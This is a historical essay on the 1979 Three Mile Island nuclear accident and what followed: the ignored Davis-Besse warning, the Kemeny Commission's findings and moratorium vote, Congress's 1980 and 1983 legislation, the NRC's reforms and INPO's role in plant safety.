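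Walker calls the accident a severe crisis, but he agrees that it did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten the health of people living nearby. The NRC sponsored his book, though he writes that the agency placed no restrictions on him.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. At Davis-Besse, the feedwater failed, the same kind of relief valve stuck open, and the operators saw the pressurizer level rise and cut back the emergency water. But the reactor was running at only nine percent of full power, so its core produced much less heat. An operator worked out the problem and closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the fuel was undamaged.

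Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood how serious this could have been. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly wrote a memo suggesting clearer instructions for operators. In February 1978, his colleague Bert Dunn warned that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core and damage the fuel. He proposed a rule telling operators when they could safely reduce the emergency flow.

The company's customer service department worried that the new rule might cause a different problem by filling the system with water, and passed the question to another group of engineers. Those engineers didn't answer it properly for months, and the company sent the utilities no new instructions before the accident. The Kemeny Commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and that the company had not told its customers.

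The NRC missed the warning too. Its staff investigated Davis-Besse but did not alert operators at other plants to the misleading pressurizer level. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months trying to get his superiors to take his concerns about Davis-Besse seriously. He finally met two NRC commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

This makes it hard to blame the accident mainly on the operators in Pennsylvania. They misread the pressurizer just as the operators in Ohio had, and the people who knew how easy this mistake was to make had not told them.

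### How the Kemeny Commission worked

Carter's executive order gave the commission no power to compel testimony. Congress granted that power in a joint resolution, which has the force of law once the President signs it. Congress passed the resolution on 21 May, and Carter signed it two days later, six weeks after creating the commission.

Few of the 12 members knew much about reactors. Kemeny was a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos at the end of the war and later assisted Albert Einstein. The others included the governor of Arizona, the president of the steelworkers' union, the head of the National Audubon Society, a sociologist and a woman who lived near the plant. Thomas Pigford, a Berkeley professor, was the specialist in nuclear engineering.

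The members therefore relied heavily on their staff, which grew to more than 60 people, many from other government agencies, including NASA and the Department of Justice. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the staff took more than 150 depositions (formal interviews under oath) and reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. They also had national laboratories run computer analyses of the accident and studied how 43 newspapers had covered it. The commission held 12 days of public hearings. It replaced both its chief counsel and its technical director, but still produced more than 30 staff reports as well as its main report.

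### People and organisations

The commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made so many mistakes. It faulted others as well as the operators. Metropolitan Edison had trained the operators badly, though the training met the NRC's standards. The control room and some of the written procedures were confusing. Babcock & Wilcox had failed to pass on what it knew. The NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and on dramatic accidents such as a large pipe break, and had paid too little attention to small leaks and to how operators might respond to them.

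The commission saw a common attitude behind all these problems. After years without a serious accident, people in the industry and the NRC had come to believe that the plants were safe enough, and they tended to assume that any plant that met the regulations was safe.

Pigford mostly agreed with the report but complained, in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, that its emphasis on people had obscured how the safety equipment performed in spite of the operators' errors. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, argued instead that some machines put an unrealistic burden on the people who run them, so the commission could not separate human problems from equipment problems so neatly. The indicator light supports Nader's argument. The operators misread it, but a light that showed the valve's real position would have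 been much harder to misread.

Many of the recommendations followed directly from the accident. The commission wanted the regulator to accredit the schools that trained operators, test operators on the plant they would run, and approve control room designs. It also wanted the regulator to look for patterns in the small failures at working reactors, which might have caught the problem at Davis-Besse. Companies that failed to report new safety information would face substantial penalties. The commission wanted the regulator to presume in favour of a safety improvement unless the cost clearly outweighed the benefit.

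### One administrator instead of five commissioners

The most far-reaching proposal was to abolish the NRC's five-member commission. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended replacing it with an executive-branch agency led by a single administrator, whom the President would appoint from outside the NRC with the Senate's consent. The administrator could reorganise the agency and would work in the same place as its senior staff. The NRC's offices were scattered around the Washington area, and during the accident it had often been unclear who was in charge.

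In 1945 the prospect of a powerful administrator had helped turn scientists against the May-Johnson bill. The Kemeny Commission proposed some checks. A committee of up to 15 people, including at least one state governor and members of the public, would monitor the agency and the industry and report to the President and Congress at least once a year. In 1956 the AEC had overridden the doubts of an expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, about the Detroit reactor. That panel would now gain the right to take part in licensing hearings and demand formal answers from the agency.

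The proposal was weaker at protecting the administrator's independence. The commission recommended a long term that would not coincide with the President's, to give the agency some continuity, but it would also have let the President remove the administrator at any time. A new President who disliked the agency's decisions could therefore have replaced its head immediately. Five commissioners with fixed, staggered terms were slower to act but much harder to pressure.

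### What the other investigators found

The NRC paid for an inquiry, lent some of the staff, and hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer from outside the agency, to direct it. In January 1980, his group issued a report that was nonetheless critical of the NRC. The group concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware, and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator.

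In 1980, Rogovin's group estimated that the core had come within 30 to 60 minutes of melting, but cameras later showed that much of it had already melted.

The Senate's Subcommittee on Nuclear Regulation, under Gary Hart of Colorado, published its own investigation in the summer of 1980. It examined the first day in detail and the cleanup, which had barely started when the Kemeny Commission finished. Hart was not neutral at the outset, since he had proposed a halt to construction permits before any of the major inquiries reported.

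In September 1980 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared eight investigations of the accident in its report *Three Mile Island*. Most investigators blamed a combination of equipment failures, poor design, inadequate training and bad procedures. The GAO added that the NRC had known about many of these problems for some time but had not considered most of them important. The investigators used much of the same evidence and interviewed many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent findings would be. Still, they worked for sponsors with quite different interests, and the Davis-Besse memos predate all eight investigations.

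### The vote on a moratorium

The Kemeny Commission argued longest about whether to recommend a temporary halt to new construction permits. Under the main proposal, the NRC would have issued none until the investigations were complete and the President and Congress had had time to consider the results, including the plan to restructure the agency. Reactors already running or under construction could have continued.

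Six members voted for this, four voted against and two abstained. The proposal failed because it needed seven votes, a majority of all the commission's members. Kemeny (1979), in *Supplemental View by John G. Kemeny*, wrote that he had voted for it and very much regretted the result. He was also one of four members who voted for a stronger version. Eight members voted for at least one of the three proposals the commission considered, but they could not agree on the conditions for a halt. Peterson, in *Supplemental View by Russell W. Peterson*, also recorded that two resolutions fell short of seven votes, although he thought the report as a whole had done what the President asked.

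The commission instead told the NRC to review each application separately. Before issuing a permit or an operating licence, the agency should consider the new safety improvements, check that the utility was competent to run the plant, and approve the state and local emergency plans. These reviews could delay a weak applicant for a long time, but they left the decision to the agency the commission wanted to replace.

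U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980) records a joint hearing at which a Senate and a House subcommittee took testimony from commissioners the day after the commission released its report. Morris Udall, chairman of the House Interior Committee, was disappointed. The Harvard Crimson's *Key Legislators Criticize Nuclear Panel's Findings* (1979) quotes him as saying that without a moratorium there would be a tendency to use "Band-Aids where surgery is required". Both chambers voted down six-month moratoriums that year, by 57 to 34 in the Senate and 254 to 135 in the House, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Power* (1979) and *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979).

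### Did the commission avoid the main question?

Nader thought the commission's own warnings plainly called for a moratorium until the changes were in place. The commission had said that improvements would achieve little if the same organisations carried them out with the same attitudes, and that an equally serious accident could happen even if everyone followed its advice. Nader blamed Kemeny for not working harder to find terms that a majority could accept. He also thought the commission had read its instructions too narrowly. Carter had asked for any appropriate recommendations based on its findings, so in Nader's view it could have considered whether the country should give up nuclear power for something better.

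The commission said it could not decide whether nuclear power should continue, because it had investigated one accident and had not studied the risks and costs of other sources of energy. It said its findings did not show either that nuclear power was too dangerous to continue or that the country should push ahead with it. If the country chose to accept the risks, the commission said, it would have to make fundamental changes to keep them tolerable.

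That is a good answer on the future of nuclear power. Six months was hardly enough to investigate the accident, and the 12 commissioners, most of whom had no background in energy policy, had no special authority to settle the larger question. The answer is less convincing on the moratorium, because the case for pausing construction permits did not depend on whether coal was safer than uranium. The commission evidently thought a pause was within its mandate, since it voted on one.

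Some of Nader's other complaints went too far. He said the commission had neglected the public's access to the agency's decisions, but it had asked for a public agenda of new rules, a real opportunity for people to comment on them, and written replies to the main objections. His complaint about money was stronger. People who wanted to challenge a reactor at a licensing hearing had to pay for their own lawyers and experts, and the commission did not propose helping them pay.

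## What did Congress itself change after Three Mile Island?

Congress put most of the changes it wanted after the accident into the NRC's authorization act for fiscal 1980. It raised fines, made new operating licences depend on emergency plans and ordered a safety review of existing reactors. But both chambers voted down a halt to construction permits, and Congress kept the NRC's five-member commission.

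### The moratorium votes

In May 1979 Congress looked likely to halt construction permits for new reactors. The House Interior Committee voted 23 to 7 for a six-month moratorium, which Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed and Udall, the chairman, opposed. Markey expected it to delay six reactors in four states. House Speaker Thomas O'Neill told reporters he would be "very surprised" if it didn't pass, according to Papers Past's *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*.

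The Senate voted first, on 17 July. Hart and Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts proposed a six-month moratorium starting in January 1980, which would have given the government time to act on the Kemeny Commission's findings. The Senate rejected it by 57 votes to 34, according to the table published by the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), a campaign group that scores legislators on environmental votes, though the written summary in LCV's *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979) gives 35 votes in favour. Later that day the Senate passed the whole bill by 97 to 1, according to Voteview's *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 178*.

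The House voted on Markey's proposal on 29 November, a month after the Kemeny Commission reported. Markey argued that the NRC should issue no new permits until the government carried out the commission's reforms. He lost by 254 to 135. About 65 percent of the representatives who voted opposed a moratorium, compared with 62 percent of the senators in July, so the commission's harsh report had not produced a majority for one.

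President Carter opposed both proposals. The NRC had also stopped issuing construction permits on its own while it studied the accident, and Markey's amendment exempted plants already under construction. The League of Conservation Voters thought the amendment would have delayed six to eight plants at most, and called its effect partly symbolic. A member could therefore vote against the moratorium without expecting new construction to start immediately. The practical argument for the moratorium was that the NRC could end its own pause at any time.

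### The joint hearing of 31 October 1979

Kemeny and seven of his fellow commissioners had appeared before Hart's and Udall's subcommittees on 31 October. Hart called it the first joint hearing of the two chambers' main committees on nuclear safety. The chambers had worked separately since the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ended two years earlier.

Hart was not reassured to hear that the equipment had basically worked and that people had made the mistakes. He asked whether reactors had become too large and complicated for anyone to run and regulate safely, and whether smaller, simpler ones would be worth the extra cost. The commission wanted new plants built far from large populations, but some plants awaiting permits were closer. Hart noticed that the commission had not asked the NRC to hold up those permits until the utilities found safer sites.

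Udall had changed his mind since May. He told the commissioners he now leaned towards a conditional moratorium, to last until the industry and its regulators had fixed their problems. He wanted to keep nuclear power available in case the country decided it was needed.

Some members of Congress were skeptical of the commission's plan to replace the NRC's five members with a single administrator. In the U.S. Congress record of the hearing, Hart said he was not convinced, because the agency would lose the diversity of views on a multimember commission. Representative Jonathan Bingham of New York said he agreed with about 95 percent of the report, but not this part. He thought that the complacency was mainly among the staff, most of whom had come from the AEC, and that a new administrator would inherit the same staff.

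Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia, who chaired the full Senate committee, hoped nobody would press Congress to move too quickly. The Senate's own investigation was still under way. Alan Simpson of Wyoming, the senior Republican on Hart's subcommittee, pointed out that the NRC bill already dealt with state emergency planning, reactor sites and operator training.

### The NRC's answer

The next day, at a hearing of another House subcommittee, Representative Robert Drinan asked Joseph Hendrie what would happen if Congress enacted all the Kemeny Commission's main recommendations. Hendrie had been the NRC's chairman during the accident, but he was still a commissioner and no longer chairman when he answered in a letter of 21 December from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979).

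Hendrie wrote that the NRC agreed with most of the recommendations and could carry out all but a few of those "without additional statutory authority". He expected to ask Congress for only a few changes in the law. He thought better training, management and emergency planning would benefit the industry in the long run, and that their cost would not fundamentally change the economics of nuclear power.

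He was less keen on recommendations that would have given outsiders more influence over the NRC. He wrote that an oversight committee might add another layer of review and slow licensing, although it might also win public support. He opposed letting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards take part in licensing hearings because he thought this would compromise its independence. His only comments on the single administrator were that the effect on the NRC would be substantial and that the industry might find one person easier to deal with.

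Hendrie was largely right about the law. In *Task V.E*, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff reviewed six areas in which the accident might have shown a need for legislation. They found that the agency had not needed a new law to supervise the cleanup or to license a wrecked reactor, and it never asked Congress to create a company to take over plants from weak utilities. Carter's reorganisation of the NRC settled a fourth question, about emergency meetings. The two areas left were accident liability, which Congress was still working on in 1986, and changes to reactor licences.

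### What the 1980 act required

Carter signed the authorization act on 30 June 1980, when the fiscal year it covered had three months left. Congress authorized $426,821,000, about 28 percent more than the year before. Some of the money was to support 146 additional resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants.

| Subject | What Congress decided | What it left to the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency plans** | A new reactor needs an adequate state, local or utility plan | The standards for a plan |
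| **Fines** | Up to $100,000 per violation, with no monthly limit | Whether to fine a company, and how much |
| **Existing reactors** | The NRC must compare each one with its most important safety rules | Which rules those are, and what to do about a reactor that falls short |
| **New sites** | Population limits that ignore differences in reactor design | The limits themselves, and when to issue them |
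| **Operators** | A plan for better training within six months | Whether to require standard courses, simulator practice or a test every six months |
| **Communication** | A direct voice line from every reactor to the NRC | How to send data on the reactor's condition |

Congress argued at length over emergency plans. In the House's first major nuclear vote after the accident, James Weaver of Oregon tried to bar operating licences in any state without an evacuation plan approved by the NRC. According to LCV's *Emergency Evacuation Plans for Nuclear Plants* (1979), 25 states with nuclear plants, including Pennsylvania, had no approved plan. Congress did not enact Weaver's rule.

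Instead, section 109 of the act gave a utility two ways to qualify for a licence. The NRC could license a reactor if it found, after consulting the new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), that a state or local plan met its guidelines. If no plan did, the NRC could still issue the licence based on a state, local or utility plan that gave "reasonable assurance" of public safety. Shapar explained that Congress did not want to punish a utility for a state's failure to submit a good plan. The act had no automatic penalty for reactors already running.

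Congress wrote this condition as a limit on how the NRC could spend its fiscal 1980 money. To make the condition last, Congress also ordered the agency to add it to its regulations. For every reactor, the NRC had to work out the largest surrounding area that people could evacuate in the time different kinds of accidents would allow.

Congress raised the maximum fine per violation twentyfold and removed a rule that kept the NRC from fining a company more than $25,000 in any 30 days. A utility that committed 40 separate violations in a month would have owed at most $25,000 under the old law, but could owe $4 million under the new one. Shapar noted that the higher maximum also applied under a 1974 law that required companies to report serious safety defects. The Kemeny Commission had recommended substantial penalties for failing to report such defects.

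Congress also made it a crime for people at companies that build reactors or supply their parts to knowingly break a safety rule in a way that could seriously weaken an essential component. The penalty was up to two years in prison and a fine of $25,000 a day. The offence did not cover people who ran the plants. The House and Senate negotiators asked the government's auditors to study whether it should, and to look into allegations about leak tests done at Three Mile Island before the accident.

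The safety review of existing reactors began as an amendment by Bingham, which the House adopted 217 to 161 on the day it rejected the moratorium. LCV complained that the NRC had exempted so many plants from newer requirements that some less than five years old were 10 to 15 years behind current standards. The NRC supported the aim but called the 120-day deadline unrealistic, because collecting the information would take 33 people working the full 120 days.

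In the final act, Congress dropped the deadline and asked for a plan "as soon as practicable", with a progress report after 90 days. The NRC had to choose the rules that mattered most, record how far each reactor complied with them, and set a schedule for solving known problems that affected many reactors. The act did not require the NRC to shut down or upgrade a reactor that compared badly with those rules. Campaigners still valued the review because they could use the results to embarrass the industry.

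Randolph had said at the October hearing that the Senate's bill contained a limited ban on new construction. The final act restricted construction permits only through the new population limits. Congress wanted these limits set without regard to reactor design because the NRC had been letting utilities build closer to towns in return for extra safety equipment. States could set stricter limits. But Congress gave the NRC no deadline, and it exempted permit applications filed by October 1979, including those for the plants Hart had asked about.

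Some of the act had little to do with the accident. Congress made it a federal crime to sabotage a nuclear plant and let the NRC keep details of plant security secret, a power the agency had requested several years earlier.

### A stronger chairman

Carter responded to the Kemeny Commission on 7 December 1979. He kept the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners but promised to give their chairman more power. The White House gave the details in *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a fact sheet dated 27 March.

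The existing law called the chairman the NRC's principal executive officer but gave all five commissioners "equal responsibility and authority" in every decision. Together they appointed nearly 80 officials. The heads of three main offices could bypass the executive director and go directly to the commissioners, and the agency's offices often pursued conflicting aims. In an emergency, the staff had to report to all five commissioners, who could not legally delegate their powers to a single member, so no one could speak for the agency when a governor called for advice.

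Under Carter's plan, the chairman would run the agency, supervise its executive director and fill most senior posts alone. In an emergency, the chairman would act for the NRC and report to the other commissioners afterwards. The five commissioners would still vote on policy, regulations and licensing cases. They would also approve the budget and a few key appointments, including the director of reactor regulation. If the commissioners disagreed about whether something was a matter of policy, the majority would decide.

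The White House argued that these decisions needed several people's judgement, and that the commissioners could hold a strong chairman to account. It denied that the plan in effect created a single administrator. GAO called the NRC's first five years complacent and also wanted a stronger chairman, but thought a commission was better at deciding safety policy. Some commissioners worried that the chairman would control what they were told. GAO suggested changing the rules on senior appointments to address some of their concerns.

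Carter also had a faster procedure for the smaller change. Under a 1977 law, a President could reorganise an agency by sending Congress a plan, which took effect unless either chamber voted against it within 60 days of session. A President could not use such a plan to abolish an independent regulatory agency, so Carter would have needed an ordinary bill to get a single administrator. Hart's subcommittee would have been among the first to consider that bill. Carter revised his plan in May, and it took effect on 1 October 1980.

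Carter created the oversight committee by executive order on 18 March 1980. It had five part-time members, though the Kemeny Commission had suggested up to 15. He also asked Congress for $500,000 to help people pay for experts at licensing hearings, mainly in communities near proposed reactors. Nader had criticised the commission for leaving out this help. By late March, Congress had not provided any money for it.

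### Licence changes before a hearing

The next change in the law resulted from the cleanup. In June 1980 the NRC let Metropolitan Edison release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged reactor's containment building without first holding a hearing. Opponents of the release sued, including Steven Sholly, a local resident.

A utility needed a licence amendment to do anything its licence did not permit, and the Atomic Energy Act gave people affected by an amendment the right to request a hearing. The NRC had been approving amendments before holding hearings if it thought they posed no significant new hazard. In November 1980 a federal appeals court ruled that if an affected person requested a hearing, the NRC had to hold it before approving the amendment, even for these amendments.

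Congress reversed this in the NRC's authorization act for fiscal 1982 and 1983. The Sholly amendment let the agency put a change to a reactor's licence into effect at once if it found that the change posed no significant hazard, and hold any hearing afterwards. NRC staff recorded in March 1982 that the Senate had limited this power to facility licences, leaving out licences for nuclear materials. The NRC's *Status of Appropriations and Authorization Legislation* (1982) records that the Senate accepted the final text that October. The bill became law in January 1983.

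The amendment let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) act before a hearing if it showed that a change posed no significant hazard. The NRC did not have to show that the change was necessary for safety, although in *Task V.E* it described the amendment as a power to act "when necessary to ensure the health and safety of the public". The amendment made it easier to approve the routine changes that every reactor needs, and it stopped opponents from delaying safety improvements by asking for a hearing. But the NRC itself decided what counted as significant, and a later hearing could not undo some changes, such as the krypton release.

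The same bill let the NRC issue temporary operating licences before hearings finished. Markey tried to remove this provision in November 1981 and lost by 304 votes to 90, as Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 277* shows. Two years earlier he had won 135 votes for a moratorium.

*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a history of the years 1979 to 1985, argues that the accident turned federal law from promoting nuclear power towards ever stricter safety standards. The votes above complicate that argument, which overstates both the earlier promotion and the later strictness. Part of its evidence for the earlier attitude is a 1978 bill to speed up licensing, which it treats as law although Congress never passed it. In the 1983 act, less than four years after the accident, Congress made licensing quicker.

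### Delegation or avoidance?

Congress was arguably right to leave most of the work to the NRC. The agency already had the legal power to change training, instruments and emergency procedures, and it employed the engineers who understood them. Utilities needed to learn how to handle a stuck valve without waiting 15 months for a statute. If Congress had written technical requirements into the law and got one wrong, it would have had to pass another law to correct it. Congress itself made some changes the NRC could not make alone, such as raising the maximum fine and creating new crimes.

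Hendrie's assurance about statutory authority was accurate, but the Kemeny Commission had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to the hazards that mattered, not that it lacked legal power. The NRC could have warned other utilities after Davis-Besse without any new law, and it had not done so. The assurance also came from a member of the NRC's governing commission, which Kemeny and his colleagues wanted to abolish.

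Congress mostly responded to criticism of the NRC's management by asking for another study. Section 302 of the 1980 act required the NRC to hire an outside reviewer and send Congress the report within about a year. The White House had already cited three investigations that found serious management problems, and had warned that leaving the law as it was would be "a continuing nuclear safety hazard". Carter's plan dealt with the confusion over who was in charge. Bingham thought the real trouble was the staff's attitudes. Neither the plan nor the act did much about those, though it is hard to see how a statute could have changed them.

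Delegation is easiest to defend for training and control rooms, where Congress had little to add, and harder to defend for old reactors that did not meet current standards and for plants proposed near large towns. Engineers could estimate the risks, but somebody had to decide whether the risks justified making a utility rebuild a plant or give up a site. Congress ordered a review of the old reactors without saying what should be done about the findings, and it exempted the pending plants from the new population limits.

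## What did the regulator and the industry change, and did it work?

The NRC had already begun to act when Hendrie assured Congress that it could do so under its existing powers. In May 1979 it issued orders that kept the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut until their owners had improved the emergency feedwater systems and given operators more training. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island was down for refuelling when the accident happened and stayed closed until 1985.

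NRC inspectors also found 148 violations by Metropolitan Edison. According to *Three Mile Island*, the agency fined the company a then-record $155,000 in October 1979. The fine would have been $725,000 without the legal limits, which Congress raised the following year.

### The licensing pause

The NRC's pause covered operating licences as well as construction permits. President Carter supported it in December 1979 but urged the agency to end it within six months. His advisers were thinking about 38 new plants that utilities expected to finish by the end of 1982. A utility with a finished reactor but no licence had to keep paying interest on the plant while buying electricity elsewhere.

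The NRC let new reactors start low-power tests again in February 1980. That August it issued its first full-power licence since the accident, to the second reactor at North Anna in Virginia, and more than 40 others got full-power licences over the next nine years. Utilities eventually withdrew the applications for construction permits that were pending in 1979, so the moratorium that Congress rejected would have delayed plants that were never built.

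### From a misleading light to a new sensor

An NRC task force under Roger Mattson, a senior official, spent the summer of 1979 working out what to change first. In May 1980 the agency combined the task force's recommendations with those of the other investigations in an action plan, NUREG-0660, which included both long research projects and urgent repairs. That November a second document, NUREG-0737, listed the items the commissioners had approved for utilities to carry out, with technical details and deadlines. Neither document was a regulation, but the NRC made most items binding through orders and licence conditions for individual plants.

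The stuck relief valve led to one of the quickest changes. In July 1979 Mattson's group asked for an instrument that showed the valve's real position, which the old indicator light did not. That autumn the NRC sent utilities the details and gave them until the start of 1980 to comply.

A utility could put a position detector on the valve or measure the flow in the pipe beyond it. The signal had to appear in the control room, with an alarm. The NRC also wanted equipment that would survive an earthquake and the heat and steam of an accident. Many utilities clamped acoustic sensors to the pipe to pick up the noise of escaping steam. Within the first minutes at Three Mile Island, such a sensor would have given the operators good reason to doubt the pressurizer level.

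Other repairs took much longer. Nobody had a proven way to measure the water level inside this type of reactor vessel, and many plants lacked a working instrument until the mid-1980s. Utilities also had to review the design of their control rooms and install a console that displayed the most important safety readings together. NRC's *Task I.D* records that the agency was still clarifying the requirements for the console in 1982.

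| Problem during the accident | What the NRC required |
|---|---|
| Operators could not tell that the relief valve was open | A direct signal of the valve's position or of flow through it |
| They had no gauge for the water around the core | Instruments to warn that the core was losing its cooling |
| Hydrogen collected in the reactor vessel | Vents at the top of the reactor system |
| Nobody in the control room had the job of standing back and analysing events | A technical adviser with engineering training on every shift |
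| Important readings were scattered among hundreds of others | A control room review and a single safety display |

Utilities rewrote their emergency procedures too. The older procedures mostly assumed that operators knew what kind of accident they were facing. The new ones started from symptoms, such as falling pressure or rising temperature, so operators could protect the core before they knew the cause. The NRC also made it harder to qualify as a senior operator and required more practice on simulators.

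To avoid another missed warning like the one from Davis-Besse, the agency set up an office to analyse failures at every working reactor and send the lessons to the other plants. It had started placing resident inspectors at plants in 1977 and now sped up the programme so that every working plant would have one.

The industry worried about a "big shopping list" of hurried requirements, while critics of the NRC thought it did not make utilities finish the list. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by POGO, a campaign group that investigates federal agencies, found that at least 62 plants were still missing one or more of 76 high-priority safety improvements. The count doesn't measure how dangerous each gap was, but one of the group's examples was serious. After a pipe break, emergency pumps draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment, and debris can clog it. The NRC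 had declared this problem resolved 11 years before the report. It later reopened the question, and in the 2000s utilities had to install much larger strainers.

The NRC also decided against requiring some expensive equipment. Physics Today's *the past and future of nuclear regulation* recounts that after the accident, European regulators began to require filters that remove radioactive material from gas released by an overpressurised containment, but American regulators did not. Three reactors at Fukushima in Japan released unfiltered gas in 2011, and about 100,000 people had to leave their homes long term. NRC staff then recommended filters for some American reactors, at $15 million to $20 million each, but the commissioners did not require them.

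### How INPO works

Within two weeks of the accident, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities formed a committee to coordinate their response. They realised that a serious accident at one company's plant could ruin all of them. They also wanted to keep the NRC from taking a larger role in managing their plants. The main body they created was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million and plans for 200 professional staff.

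Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced people from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews work, and compares what it sees with INPO's standards, which are higher than the NRC's minimum rules. The company has to say how it will correct the problems the team finds. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and tells the chief executive the grade privately.

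INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. At an annual meeting, its president showed the chief executives every plant's name and grade. An executive with a poor grade sat among peers whose companies he was putting at risk. Many of these executives had come up through coal plants or finance and knew little about reactors. INPO found that top management often did not know about safety problems at its own plants.

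Insurance added financial pressure to the embarrassment. Utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to a reactor and the cost of buying replacement electricity. It considers INPO's grades when setting premiums and requires its members to belong to INPO, so a company that left INPO would have trouble insuring its plants.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), called this arrangement "communitarian regulation" and judged it surprisingly successful. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, he described appalling safety practices before the accident and credited INPO with much of the change that followed. Many of INPO's early leaders came from the nuclear navy and brought its strict ideas about procedures and personal responsibility to companies that had treated reactors like any other boiler.

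Rees also argued that INPO needed the NRC's backing, and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best example. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators and supervisors routinely slept on duty, and it shut the plant for two years. INPO then bypassed the executives and went to the board of directors. Because the NRC had made the company's failure public and very expensive, the board responded to the peer pressure and replaced the company's top managers.

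### Should INPO's reports be secret?

The public does not see INPO's evaluations or grades. NRC staff can read the evaluations, but residents near Peach Bottom could not find out that the industry's own inspectors were unhappy with the plant.

INPO's defenders say engineers would admit fewer mistakes if their words could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A campaign group founded by Ralph Nader sued to obtain some of the reports on plant events that INPO had given the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish. The judges were concerned that companies would otherwise stop supplying it.

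The need for candour is a good reason to protect what individual workers tell an inspector, but a weaker reason to hide a plant's overall grade, which insurers and rival executives already know. If grades were published, though, companies would fight over every point and INPO would be tempted to grade more leniently.

Secrecy matters more when the NRC relies on INPO. In 1985 the agency decided to depend on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing its own binding rules. Congress had required the NRC by law to regulate training, and a federal court ruled in 1990 that relying on accreditation did not satisfy that requirement. In 1993 the agency issued a rule that made proper staff training a legal duty, and INPO kept its accreditation programme.

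### Did the plants become safer?

American plants ran much better after the mid-1980s. *Three Mile Island* reports that they produced 50 to 60 percent of their full-power output in the 1970s and about 70 percent a decade later. According to the industry's own figures, a typical plant was able to produce 63 percent of its time-adjusted maximum output in 1980 and almost 90 percent in 2000, and unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one.

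Fewer shutdowns matter for safety because each one depends on backup equipment working correctly, as the feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island should have. Safety system failures and workers' radiation doses also fell. By the industry's count, events that the NRC considered significant dropped from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997.

It is much harder to say what caused the improvement. The NRC's requirements and INPO's inspections began at almost the same time and applied to every plant, so there are no reactors without them for comparison. Utilities also had more experience by then and a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. In the late 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought plants from smaller owners. INPO and the NRC probably contributed more to the early improvement than to the later gains.

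These averages can also hide a dangerous plant. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had given the warning in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the water. NRC inspectors and INPO's teams had missed the damage for years. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the owner run it until mid-February 2002.

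### What did the changes cost?

The requirements were most expensive at unfinished plants. Adding a pipe support to a drawing costs little, but moving pipes and cables in a half-built reactor means tearing out completed work and paying interest on the whole project during the delay.

Plants were already taking longer to build and costing more before the accident. Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported soon afterwards that costs had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and partly because of tighter regulation. The average time to build a plant had grown from about seven years in 1970 to twelve.

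Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. In the United States, costs rose steeply among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972. Those still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident generally cost much more than those already finished. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the new rules, because the unfinished plants were also later and often larger designs, and their owners faced high inflation. The figures also leave out interest during construction, so they understate the cost of delays.

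Utilities had also spent $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, on plants they never finished, according to POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE*. By 1983 companies had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45 percent of the commercial capacity they had ordered.

### Did Three Mile Island end reactor orders?

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, though people blame it for the decades without new orders that followed. According to Time, utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, the peak year, and only two in 1978. Koomey adds in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?* that they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

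Cancellations were common by then as well. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* counts 40 cancelled orders in the four years before it and 61 in the six years or so after it. Both work out at about ten a year. (*Three Mile Island* gives only 28 by early 1985, apparently on a narrower definition.)

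The main reason was that utilities had ordered far too much capacity. In the 1960s and early 1970s they expected demand for electricity to keep doubling about every ten years, but it grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. Coal plants were also often cheaper, and rising interest rates especially hurt nuclear plants because so much of their cost comes before they sell any electricity.

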